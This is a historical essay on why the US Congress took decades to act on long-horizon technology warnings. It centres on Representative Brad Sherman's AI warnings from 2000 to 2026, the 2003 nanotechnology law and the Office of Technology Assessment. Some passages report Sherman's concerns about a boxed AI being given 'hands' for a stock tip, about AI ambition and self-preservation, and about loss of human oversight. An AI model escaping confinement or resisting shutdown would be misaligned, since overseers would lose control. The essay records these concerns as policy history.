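# Why legislatures took decades to act on long-horizon technology warnings

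## What is a long-horizon warning, and what can a legislature do with one?

Legislatures often hear about a danger from a new technology long before they pass a law about it. Artificial intelligence is a recent case. At a House Science Committee hearing on 9 April 2003, Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, asked four witnesses how many years it would take to build an intelligence surpassing any human's. Three gave figures between 25 and 45 years, and the fourth hoped it would never happen (*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003).

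More than 23 years later, in December 2026, Congress had still passed no law setting safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One of the bills before it, the FRONTIER Act, would set requirements for independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill in July 2026, and it was still pending as the congressional term neared its end.

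A long-horizon warning is a public, specific statement to legislators that a serious harm may arrive ten or more years later. It must be public and specific so that someone can check afterwards who heard what, and when. The threshold is ten years because a member of the House faces five elections in that time, and many of those who hear the warning will have left before anyone can tell whether it was right. Some stay, such as Zoe Lofgren, who sat on the Science Committee in 2003 and was seeking to chair it in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

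The 2003 exchange fits this definition only if one combines what several speakers said. The witnesses who gave the nearest dates, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, were broadly enthusiasts. The political scientist Langdon Winner, who feared a "successor species" to humanity, gave no date. When a warning is spread across several speakers, careful historians can disagree about when a legislature first received it.

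### Five stages of response

A stage of response is how far a legislature has gone on a warning. The costs below generally rise from top to bottom.

| Stage | What happens | What it costs the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A member raises the risk in a speech or a question | A few minutes, and no commitment from anyone else |
| Hearing | A committee questions witnesses in public | A morning that some other subject then loses |
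| Mandated study | A law orders an agency or academy to investigate and report back | Modest sums, and some awkwardness if the findings call for action |
| Funded programme | The legislature pays for research, an office or preparations | Money that other programmes want, usually every year |
| Binding rule | A law tells people or firms what they must or must not do | A fight with whoever bears the cost, and blame if the warning proves wrong |

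A binding rule can cost investors money before it exists. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterm elections of November 2026, partly because investors feared that a new Congress would slow AI development, Claims Journal reported.

Legislatures sometimes combine these stages. The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which was before the Science Committee in 2003, combined a study with a programme. It would have authorized $2.1 billion over three years, according to InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns*, and required the National Academy of Sciences to review the work every three years, including how well it dealt with ethical and societal concerns. But the programme's main purpose was to promote nanotechnology, and research on those concerns was one part of it. A historian could count such a programme as a response to the warnings, even though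 most of the money would speed up the development of a technology that some of the warners feared.

Reaching a stage on paper may also change very little. In fiscal year 2001 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for much basic research, invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology. The House Science Committee heard that few researchers applied and that the NSF funded none of those who did. At the same hearing one member, Mike Honda, complained that advice from advisory committees often "gets lost in the wash".

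The phrase "decades of delay" is therefore ambiguous. Counting from the day Sherman asked his question, the delay before a mention is zero. The delay before a mandated study also looks short, since SpaceNews listed, among the changes to the nanotechnology bill, a Sherman amendment adding the possible development of "non-human intelligence" to the research on societal concerns. That was a minor response, though, because it was only a phrase in a bill about something else. After 23 years, there is still no binding federal rule. Someone who claims that Congress reacted almost at once and someone who claims that it did nothing for two decades may be looking at the same record, so neither claim means much unless its author names the stage being measured.

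### How a bill moves through Congress

Introducing a bill is easy. By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The chamber's presiding officer sends each bill to the committee or committees responsible for its subject, and most bills get no further.

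A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides which subjects get hearings and which bills get markups. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. In 2003 the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, held a hearing to air concerns about nanotechnology before his members voted, and announced a markup for 30 April, Semiconductor Digest reported. He expected the bill to reach the House floor soon afterward, according to the committee's summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Minority members don't control the calendar, so the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam could only push for a September 2026 markup of the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

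After a bill clears committee, it still needs floor time, most of which the majority's leaders control. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had to press congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI legislation (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House members can force a bill to the floor if 218 of them sign a petition, but that normally requires some majority members to defy their own leaders.

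Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president may veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to start again. The AI bills of 2026 had until 3 January 2027, when Democrats were due to take control of both chambers and gain the subpoena power that comes with it (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

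Committees divide their work by subject, which makes it awkward to handle a risk that touches many subjects and has not yet appeared in any of them. One remedy is to create a new committee. In a November 2026 letter complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly", Senator John Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI to work alongside the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

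An authorization is a law that permits a programme or office, often with a ceiling on what it may spend. A separate law, called an appropriation, supplies the money, normally for one year. The nanotechnology bill of 2003 would have authorized up to $350 million for research at the NSF, but the foundation could not have spent any of it until Congress also appropriated the funds.

An office's legal authorization can be entirely separate from its funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies for it, then stopped its funding in 1995 without repealing the law that established it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts. The office therefore still exists in law, with no staff or budget. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final spending law included no money for it. The federal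 AI standards office, by contrast, was already operating when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Annual funding votes are a particular weakness for slow risks, because a programme that takes twenty years to show a benefit needs Congress to fund it about twenty times.

In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government comes from the majority in the House of Commons, drafts most of the bills that become law, and controls most of the chamber's timetable. Select committees can investigate a risk and publish recommendations, and ministers reply to them, but a committee cannot introduce a government bill that ministers do not want. A warning can therefore get a committee hearing quite easily and then wait years for a minister to take it up. A government with a secure majority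 usually gets the laws it wants, so delay in a parliamentary system comes mostly from the government. In Washington, a committee chair, a party leader, the other chamber or the president can each cause it.

### Assessment, foresight and forecasting

Technology assessment gives lawmakers a structured study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, along with policy options. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications" of such effects for members to weigh when writing laws. Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions now.

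Forecasting differs from both assessment and foresight in that a forecaster commits to a statement about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, that can later be checked. Kurzweil's answer to Sherman was 26 years, which points to 2029. People doing an assessment would focus less on the year than on who gains, who loses and what a legislature could do about it. People doing foresight might take all the answers Sherman received, including "never", and look for measures that would make sense under each.

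Assessment depends on forecasting. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University and another of the 2003 witnesses, told the House Science Committee that any study of a technology's effects on society starts from an assumption about which technology will exist. She asked whether researchers should prepare for clothing that whispers people's names to its wearer or for swarms of self-replicating machines. Colvin called forecasting "a dangerous game" and wanted the money spent on studying the health effects of tiny particles already in use. Foresight makes a study less dependent on a single guess, but a legislator who receives four futures instead of one may have no clear idea of what to do now.

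### The hindsight problem

The main danger in asking why legislatures were slow is that people remember the warnings that came true and forget the false alarms. The 2003 hearing included both. Much of the discussion was about self-replicating machines built at the scale of atoms. Kurzweil called self-replication "the source of the greatest danger in the world", but nobody has built these machines. The summary of *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) also includes his forecast that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. The members at the hearing had to listen to all of this, while a reader searching the transcript today will stop at Sherman's question about intelligence and skip the rest.

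Expert opinion did not separate the two clearly either. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". According to the committee's briefing paper, many experts had dismissed Joy's fears as science fiction. That dismissal looks sound so far for nanoscale robots, but much less so for intelligent machines.

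Suppose legislators hear twenty long-horizon warnings in a decade and two turn out to be right. A historian who studies only those two will find every year of delay inexcusable, but a legislature that had acted on all twenty would have imposed costs eighteen times for harms that never came. Acting on all twenty could still be justified. If each warning has a one in ten chance of being right, the expected benefit of acting exceeds the cost whenever the harm avoided is more than ten times that cost. But nobody can estimate that chance without counting the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

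False alarms are hard to count. If a law prevents a harm, the warning behind it can later look like a false alarm. Other forecasts carry conditions that people forget. Peterson's written testimony estimated that a project to build molecular factories would take 10 to 15 years, assuming a large, well-funded effort, so the factories' absence in 2026 does not refute the estimate. A fair test would collect warnings by the date they were made, before looking at how they turned out, and would keep the ones that proved wrong in the sample.

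### Competing explanations for delay

Slow action has five competing explanations. Legislators may lack the expertise, or the expert staff, to tell a serious warning from a fanciful one. They may understand the warning but delay acting because voters would feel the drawbacks before the next election and the benefits long after it. Urgent matters may keep pushing a distant risk off the agenda. Companies and other organised groups that would lose out under a rule may lobby against it, while the people it would protect are scattered or not yet born. Finally, waiting may have been sensible, given what anyone knew at the time.

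## What was Congress told about advanced AI before 2015, and how did it respond?

Much of what Congress heard about superhuman AI before 2015 came from Brad Sherman, who had raised the subject nearly three years before the 2003 hearing. On the evening of 17 May 2000, just before the House went into recess, he ended a speech on trade with China by telling colleagues that he planned a bill to create a national commission on "engineered intelligence" (Congressional Record, 2000). He meant minds that biologists, computer engineers, or both together might one day build. His staff had advised him to leave the topic out because he would be the only member talking about it and would "look weird".

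Sherman's argument was about lead time. Einstein had written to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb only a few years before it existed, and, he said, "the science developed more quickly than the ethics". Sherman thought biologists might engineer an intelligence well above the human level within 20, 30 or 50 years, though he did not know whether they or the chip makers would get there first. He asked only that a few people "a lot smarter than I am" spend a few years working out what to do. The speech was a mention, the lowest stage of response, and the idea went no further at the time.

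### Why the committee held the 2003 hearing

The House Science Committee called its hearing of 9 April 2003 to discuss nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, rather than AI. Its stated purpose was to examine the technology's societal implications before members voted on a bill to fund it. The staff's briefing paper cited Bill Joy's article and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published the previous November, in which intelligent, self-replicating nanoscale robots threaten humanity.

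Many members were at least as worried about the public's reaction as about nanotechnology itself. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, warned that bad publicity had already hurt nuclear power, genetically modified food and stem cell therapies. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, wrote that research on the risks would weaken groups that "unfairly portray" nanotechnology as too dangerous to pursue. Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman, did not share the fear that tiny robots would turn the world into "gray goo", but he worried that the debate might become muddled. These members saw studying the harms partly as a way to reassure people, and a warning that machines might replace humanity would not help with that.

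According to the House Science Committee's transcript, Boehlert asked each witness for the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology, and none of the four named machine intelligence. Ray Kurzweil named self-replication, especially in the hands of terrorists, and wanted far more money for defences. Vicki Colvin named the health and environmental effects of existing particles, and Langdon Winner named irreversible harm in general. Christine Peterson agreed with Colvin that the near-term effects needed more funding, and repeated her request for a review of whether anyone could build molecular factories.

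Sherman brought up intelligence when his turn came. He spent almost all of his five minutes on his own remarks, calling intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and imagining a Neanderthal meeting a Cro-Magnon and asking, "Is that us?" He then asked the witnesses how many years "any of the branches of nanotechnology" would need to produce an intelligence surpassing any known human's. "Just shout out a number of years," he told them, advising them to choose one long enough that no one would hold them to it, "because we will forget your answer in less than a decade".

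Kurzweil estimated 26 years, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30, adding that she was surprised anyone had asked. Winner said he hoped it would never happen, and predicted that the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn that researchers were working towards a successor to the human species. Kurzweil objected that the technology would enhance humans rather than replace them. Boehlert then reminded the room that Sherman had offered to buy lunch, and the next member asked about genetically modified crops.

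Only one other member, Texas Democrat Chris Bell, returned to the subject. He said that talk of a post-human species would scare people, and asked Colvin whether creating one was really the goal of nanotechnology research. She answered that such possibilities were too distant to study with much accuracy.

This exchange was thin evidence. Nobody defined intelligence, gave reasons for a number or attached a probability to it, and Kurzweil was the only one of the four witnesses known for work on AI. The question covered genetic engineering and brain implants as well as computers, but a summary from the time, *House Science Committee Hearing on H.R. 766* (2003), gives it as when "artificial intelligence" would surpass human intelligence, and the answers as 25 to 45 years.

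### The clause that became law

The committee approved the nanotechnology bill on 1 May, by which time its three-year cost had risen to $2.36 billion, according to Mark (2003), in *Nanotechnology Hits Congressional Fast Track*. Semiconductor Digest reported that the bill now included Sherman's amendment on "nonhuman intelligence". Six days later the House passed the bill 405 to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. President George W. Bush signed the final version into law that December.

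The law Congress passed, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, uses stronger wording than "nonhuman intelligence". It requires the U.S. national nanotechnology programme to ensure that people consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns as the technology develops, including its potential use in enhancing human intelligence and in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause almost certainly came from Sherman, who had put the same subject into the same part of the House bill, though someone rewrote it before it became law.

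This part of the law required agencies to set up a research programme to identify societal concerns, make nanotechnology research centres include work on those concerns, combine that work with the laboratory research "insofar as possible", and hold public discussions. Superhuman AI was only an example of a concern, so an agency could carry out all four duties without funding a study of it. The annual report to Congress had to show agencies' total spending on the concerns, but not how much went to AI. The clause had no deadline and no official responsible for it.

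Congress also mentioned AI in a second place, where it told the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to do a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines for its responsible development. AI was the last of the six topics it listed, after self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies and the enhancement of human intelligence.

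The witnesses influenced the law more than such a short hearing would suggest. Winner had asked for panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, and the law includes citizens' panels among the public discussions it suggests. Kurzweil's defensive technologies are on the list of six. Colvin wanted five percent of the nanotechnology budget for research on social, ethical and environmental effects, but Congress set no fixed share.

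Peterson got a version of her feasibility review. She had wanted supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing to argue their case before unbiased physicists, but Congress instead asked the National Research Council whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for making materials and devices. That changed the question, because chemists already knew that molecules can arrange themselves into simple structures, and the dispute was over programmable factories. *A Matter of Size*, the council's 2006 report, accepted self-assembly for simple materials. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the more ambitious systems might become, and it recommended experiments. Though uncertain, this was a usable answer about a distant technology, and Congress had it within three years.

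The AI clause seems to have had much less effect. In March 2005, about fifteen months after it became law, Sherman asked the same committee for a study of humanlike computers. In the debate that followed, neither he nor anyone else mentioned that the 2003 law already covered something similar. Although the clause mandated a study inside a funded programme, in practice it was closer to a mention. Congress has since amended the act, changing the outside reviews from every three years to every four, and the AI wording was still in the version current at the end of 2022.

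### A study agreed in 2004 and rejected in 2005

Sherman raised the subject again in May 2004, at a committee hearing on a supercomputing bill, when he asked how close anyone was to a machine intelligent enough to deserve the minimum wage. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, said "we are quite far from that", because the connections in a human brain far exceeded anything that engineers could build or foresee. Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, put the most intelligent device then possible "between a worm and an insect". The House Committee on Science's report *High-Performance Computing Revitalization Act of 2005* (2005) contains both answers and the 2005 debate.

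When the committee amended the bill that June, Sherman proposed a review of the ethical and societal implications of the research. Boehlert did not want to hold up research until a study was finished, but he promised to find a compromise. They agreed that the NSF should support research into the implications of computers able to mimic human abilities to learn, reason and make decisions. The House passed the bill with that language, but the Senate ran out of time to consider it.

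The bill came back in January 2005 without the compromise, so Sherman offered the compromise again, word for word, on 17 March, though he himself called it "watered down". Boehlert conceded that he was going back on an agreement. He said that the bill's sponsor, Judy Biggert of Illinois, opposed the language, as did industry and the administration, and that it had caused trouble with the Senate when he tried to attach it to another of Biggert's bills. He said he might have supported it anyway if the problem were pressing, but he believed the experts agreed that such machines were a long way off, and he preferred to spend the money on underfunded science.

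Biggert called the amendment "a solution in search of a problem" and quoted Marburger and Stevens. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, joked that Sherman would worry less if Arnold Schwarzenegger were a Democrat, and said that Congress need not yet plan for "the Terminator". Sherman asked whether members of the Transportation Committee would pay for a bridge that was going to collapse in 26 years. The amendment lost 17 to 19. All the Democrats who voted supported it, and all the Republicans who voted opposed it. The Congressional Research Service (2005) noted the defeat in a briefing for Congress that October. By then the House had passed the bill by voice vote, without the study.

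This is the best available record of Congress deciding what to do about the warning. A simple shortage of expertise doesn't explain the delay well, since both sides had expert testimony. But the experts had answered different questions, with the 2003 panel addressing how long superhuman intelligence might take and the 2004 panel addressing how capable machines already were. A device could rank between a worm and an insect in 2004 and still reach the human level by 2029 if progress was fast enough. No one present pointed this out. Congress's own analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment might have, but the office had lost its funding ten years earlier.

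Sherman also overstated his case. He told the committee that the consensus in 2003 had been 25 years, but only two of the four witnesses had given a similar estimate. He later added in written comments that no expert had called 25 years unrealistically short, although Colvin had estimated 45.

Organised interests were clearly present, since Boehlert listed industry among the opponents, though he did not say which companies had objected or why. Reasonable caution explains less than it might seem to, because uncertainty about a distant danger is a good reason to delay a binding rule, but Sherman was asking for research, which is how a legislature reduces that uncertainty. The NSF, which would have had to arrange the research, was not resisting. Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat, said the foundation had found the proposal consistent with work it already supported on the social effects of information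 technology. Boehlert said, less warmly, that the NSF could "probably live with it".

Jurisdiction also mattered, because the committee that had heard the warning had no authority over the Pentagon's research arm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA was the agency most openly trying to build "cognitive" computers, which would learn from experience and reason about their own goals and abilities. Sherman pointed out that it had published a plan for them that February, and Biggert replied that neither the bill nor the committee covered DARPA.

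### Jokes in committee and in the press

On Wednesday, 7 June 2006, the committee met to amend bills on science education and grants for young researchers (Inside Higher Ed; Cavanagh, 2006, *House Committee Backs Math-Science Bills*). Sherman offered no amendment this time. He said that a supercomputer exceeding human intelligence might be about 25 years away, and he hoped that some of the researchers the bills would support might work on making such machines "avoid self-awareness … and ambition". Boehlert replied, "My grandson has a Gameboy that exceeds my intelligence."

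The political gossip site Wonkette covered the story under the headline "Protecting Your Family From the Robot Menace" and joked that if Sherman wanted robots without self-awareness, ambition or intelligence, he should get them elected to Congress.

Ridicule did not cost Sherman his seat, and sixteen other Democrats had voted with him the year before. Still, his staff had predicted the ridicule in 2000, and it may have discouraged members who cared less about the subject than he did. A joke also let the chairman move on without saying whether the forecast was wrong.

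The forecast's date shifted, a weakness that nobody mocked. Kurzweil's 26 years, counted from 2003, ended in 2029. In 2006 Sherman was still saying about 25 years, which would mean about 2031. A warning whose date keeps moving is hard to check and easy to put off, so a fixed year would have served Sherman better.

### Outside the Science Committee

In March 2007 the Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy for both chambers but does not write bills, released a report called *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*. It discussed the "Singularity", the idea that some time after 2020 technology might begin to advance so fast that human society would become unrecognisable. The idea had now appeared under the name of a second committee, one with no particular link to Sherman. But the report only added another mention of the idea, because it gave no agency anything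 to do.

In December 2007, Sherman gave his fullest account of the danger to a health technology conference rather than to Congress. His office posted the speech as *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and updated the text in October 2013, so some lines may have been added after he gave it. At least one footnote was added later, because it cites an article from spring 2008.

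The posted text contains arguments that later became common in debates about AI. Sherman said more intelligent computers would help people build still more intelligent ones, "a positive feedback loop". He disagreed with people who trusted that a malevolent computer could do no harm while confined to a box, because he expected somebody to give it hands "in return for a good stock tip". He also distinguished intelligence from ambition, which he defined as a survival instinct combined with a desire to change the world in order to survive, and usually to expand. He said his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. A very intelligent computer might be as unambitious as the washing machine, and he had urged DARPA to aim for that.

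Sherman expected the benefits of AI to come gradually and long before the dangers, whereas nuclear technology had begun with a bomb. That would give society far more time than the six years between Einstein's letter and Hiroshima, "unless we choose to squander the next few decades". He feared that philosophers and everyone else would ignore the issues until they arrived. He again cited the 2003 hearing for his timetable, this time describing it as a consensus that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. His question in 2003 had not mentioned that test. He did not mention the AI clause in the nanotechnology law or the National Research Council's review, which had come out the year before.

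By then Sherman chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade, so he could call hearings himself. In June 2008 he held one on whether human genetic modification needed international regulation, which covered the biological side of "engineered intelligence". The subcommittee did not hold a separate hearing on the computer side, perhaps because treaties fell more clearly within its jurisdiction than software did.

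### The same request, years later

In September 2021, when the Science Committee was amending another research measure, Sherman's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2021) proposed only to add the words "(including AI safety and control)" after "intelligence". This was a better request than the 2003 clause in one respect, because it named an existing field of research that an agency could fund.

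In June 2026 Sherman drafted two amendments to the annual defence bill. The first, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), was a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that binds nobody. It urged the government to work with frontier AI companies on research to control whether their systems develop self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication or goals of their own. He had used two of these terms twenty years earlier, at the time of the Gameboy joke. He could now also say whom the government should work with, because companies were selling the technology he had been describing.

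### How the forecasts look from 2026

None of the dates implied by the 2003 answers had arrived by December 2026. Kurzweil's answer points to 2029, Peterson's to between 2028 and 2033, and Colvin's to 2048. By then, AI could outdo leading specialists in parts of mathematics and complete many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though it was weaker at open-ended work that is hard to check. Sherman never defined surpassing "any known human intelligence", so it is unclear whether this counts. Kurzweil's and Peterson's dates still look reasonable, and much better than Marburger's judgement that nothing comparable to a brain was foreseeable. Marburger had compared hardware, but AI overtook people at many tasks without matching the brain's wiring.

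Predictions about how advanced AI would be built were less accurate. Sherman understood Kurzweil to mean that engineers would copy the human brain, and the 2003 law treats superhuman AI as a possible product of nanotechnology. Developers instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. If Congress had passed a binding rule in 2003 based on what it had heard, the rule would probably have covered brain scanning or molecular machines and might have missed these neural networks.

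Much of the warning was also too vague to turn into a rule. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, and nobody told Congress what level of ability should trigger a restriction or whom it should apply to. "Ambition" was a more useful term than it sounded, because researchers can at least test whether a system resists being switched off. But in 2005 there were no ambitious computers for a law to restrict.

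None of this excuses the decision to turn down the study. A commission in 2000 or an NSF research programme in 2005 would not have needed to know when or how advanced AI would arrive, or how to define self-awareness. Producing better definitions would have been part of their work. Sherman was still working on definitions in 2026. His second defence amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), would have widened a definition in the bill to include AI able to cause "widespread loss of human oversight or control" of critical infrastructure or essential government functions. Officials could try to test for that, but they would find it much harder to test for the next item on his list, "indicator properties of self awareness".

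## What did the Office of Technology Assessment do, and did it see slow risks coming?

Analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) might have cleared up the confusion over expert testimony in the 2005 debate if the office had still been open. The office's record gives some idea of whether better advice makes a legislature notice slow risks.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s Congress was voting on a Moon programme and a fast-growing research budget, and much of its expert advice came from the agencies asking for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senator Edward Bartlett, an Alaska Democrat, complained in 1963 that committees often depended on "the very scientists who will spend the money". He proposed a science office for Congress, but his bill never reached the Senate floor.

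Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, had the broader aim of limiting pollution and other side effects of technology. In 1966 he began promoting "technology assessment", in which experts would watch new technologies and warn Congress of harm in advance. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) describes the resistance Daddario met. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, testified that societies were too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, "even in the past". He wanted Congress to charge polluters a fee instead. Industry leaders feared regulation, and critics mocked the idea of technology assessment as "technology arrestment".

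Ruff had a point about prediction, and some of OTA's later forecasts were quite inaccurate. But a government can only charge for a harm that somebody has identified and measured, so a pollution fee does little about a danger that is decades away.

Daddario answered the critics by promising that the new office would supply information and regulate nothing. He also stressed that Congress needed advice that did not come from the president, and Kunkle considers this need the main reason Congress created the office. Complaints about relying on the president for advice had begun under Kennedy and grew sharper under Richard Nixon, whose administration had backed a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system against the advice of some of its own scientists. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, says many people saw its creation as part of Congress reasserting itself against Nixon.

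The House debate of February 1972 supports Kunkle's view. The original bill would have let the president appoint four of the office's eleven board members. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted the director and two agency heads with those four and argued that the president would control the board by 7 to 4. The House replaced it with a board made up only of members of Congress, then passed the bill 256 to 118. Republicans split almost evenly, and some wanted to give the work to Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, replied that the auditors examined decisions only "after the water is over the dam". Nixon signed the bill on 13 October 1972, nine years after Bartlett introduced his own bill.

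### How the office worked

The final law gave OTA a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, so neither could control it alone. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early.

Only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start an assessment. A chair could ask for one on the chair's own behalf or for the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. An ordinary member could not start one, so someone in Sherman's position, worried about a subject that colleagues found weird, would first have had to persuade a chair, as he would have needed to do to get a hearing.

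For each assessment, a small team of OTA staff hired outside contractors and consulted advisory panels that included people with opposing interests. Outside reviewers commented on the work. The final report set out policy options and their likely effects, but did not recommend one. Members of both parties could therefore use the same report, though its neutrality also made it easier to do nothing. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* lists what was supposed to follow publication: a press conference, mailings to Congress, staff briefings, hearings and, finally, legislation.

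The office was small for the range of subjects it covered. Its budget rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, and Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985. OTA put the number at about 200, probably because it included contractors. More than half of its research staff had doctorates. Over two decades the office produced about 750 publications, or roughly 35 a year, counting background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

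### How the early warnings gave way to requests

Daddario had wanted OTA to give early warnings, but Kunkle argues that Congress soon turned it into a service that answered committees' questions. The 1972 law created an advisory council that included ten members from outside government, and OTA's early supporters hoped they would help choose what it studied. But the board approved the first study without consulting the council, because the senators did not want to wait a month for its next meeting. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted that study to settle a dispute over generic drugs between drug manufacturers and government experts. This was a reasonable use of the office, but it was not early warning, because the dispute was already before his subcommittee. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 over the council's small role.

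OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to choose more of the subjects himself and drew up a list of priorities. Board members disliked his push for independence, and he lasted barely a year. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, asked committees each year what they needed and stayed for 14 years.

Some board members cared about the long term. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican who chaired the board, wrote in an annual report of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that Congress needed clear information about the longer-term consequences of technology, "lest these considerations get lost in the drive to cut budgets". He was responding to the Balanced Budget Act of 1985, and ten years later Congress eliminated OTA's funding. But even with a sympathetic board, OTA usually needed an interested committee before it could study a subject.

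Kunkle also thinks that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects after 1984, when its analysts criticised President Reagan's plans for missile defence in space. The administration accused the office of exposing defence secrets, but the charge did not hold up. Kunkle may overstate how cautious OTA became, because it studied climate change a few years later.

### A climate study, from request to law

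In 1988 six congressional committees asked OTA whether the United States could reduce its carbon dioxide emissions in the near term. Scientists had already raised the alarm about global warming, so OTA's task was to work out what Congress could do about it.

The core team had a project director, four analysts and two research assistants. They hired contractors, including Battelle and Princeton University, and set up separate advisory groups for different parts of the economy. The energy group included the National Coal Association and the American Petroleum Institute as well as the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation. The transport group had people from Ford and General Motors alongside the Center for Auto Safety. The advisers criticised the work but did not have to endorse it, so none could veto a finding.

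The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) planned to deliver a report in the summer of 1990, according to the LTER Network, a group of ecological research sites. *Changing by Degrees* came out in February 1991, more than two years after the request. By then, the Congress that had asked for it had been over for two years, although many of its members were still in office.

The report compared three paths over 25 years, measuring emissions in 2015 against those of 1987:

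| Path | What it assumed | Emissions in 2015 | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Existing trends and regulations | About 50 percent higher | None |
| Moderate | Measures that would mostly pay for themselves, such as better insulation | 15 percent higher | A net saving |
| Tough | Harder or more expensive measures using technology that was available or nearly so | 20 to 35 percent lower | Between a saving of $20 billion and a cost of $150 billion, in 1987 dollars |

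OTA's analysts understood why slow risks are hard for a legislature. They warned that Congress could not wait to see the full damage before deciding whether to limit emissions, because the effects come decades or centuries after the gases are released. They also counted Congress's own slowness as part of the problem. The latest renewal of the Clean Air Act had taken ten years, and they expected implementation to take another 10 to 20. Federal support for research was also inconsistent. After oil prices fell, federal research money for renewable energy dropped by 90 percent in real terms between 1980 and 1990.

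OTA's forecasts were weaker than its reasoning. U.S. energy emissions in 2015 were only about a tenth higher than in 1987, a little below the Moderate path, even though Congress had never passed a comprehensive climate law. One reason was that shale drilling made natural gas cheap, and power companies burned it instead of coal. OTA had assumed in its model that gas prices would rise by 4.8 percent a year. The Base path therefore overstated how much emissions would rise if Congress did not act, but OTA was right that existing policies would not cut them much.

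The committees had also asked OTA to look only 25 years ahead. OTA reported estimates that stabilising the atmosphere would require cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by at least 50 to 80 percent, which would mean replacing most fossil fuels. Its analysts thought 25 years was too short for that, so none of their three paths included it, although they argued that research on other energy sources should start at once. The period Congress had chosen therefore led the study to leave out most of the solution to a slow problem.

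Congress also received advice from the U.S. Department of Energy, which sent it the report *Limiting Net Greenhouse Gas Emissions in the United States* in September 1991. President George H. W. Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 24 October 1992, about four years after the committees had approached OTA (Cawley and Fontaine, *The Energy Policy Act of 1992*, 1992). The act promoted energy efficiency and renewable energy, as OTA's options had, but there is no clear evidence that these measures came from its report. The act did not include a carbon tax, which OTA had described as a particularly effective way to target the worst emitters. On the central question of how far to cut emissions, Congress followed one mandated study with another. EBSCO's *Energy Policy Act of 1992 (EPACT92)* explains that the act's section on climate change ordered the energy secretary to send Congress a report by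 October 1994.

### What OTA told Congress about AI

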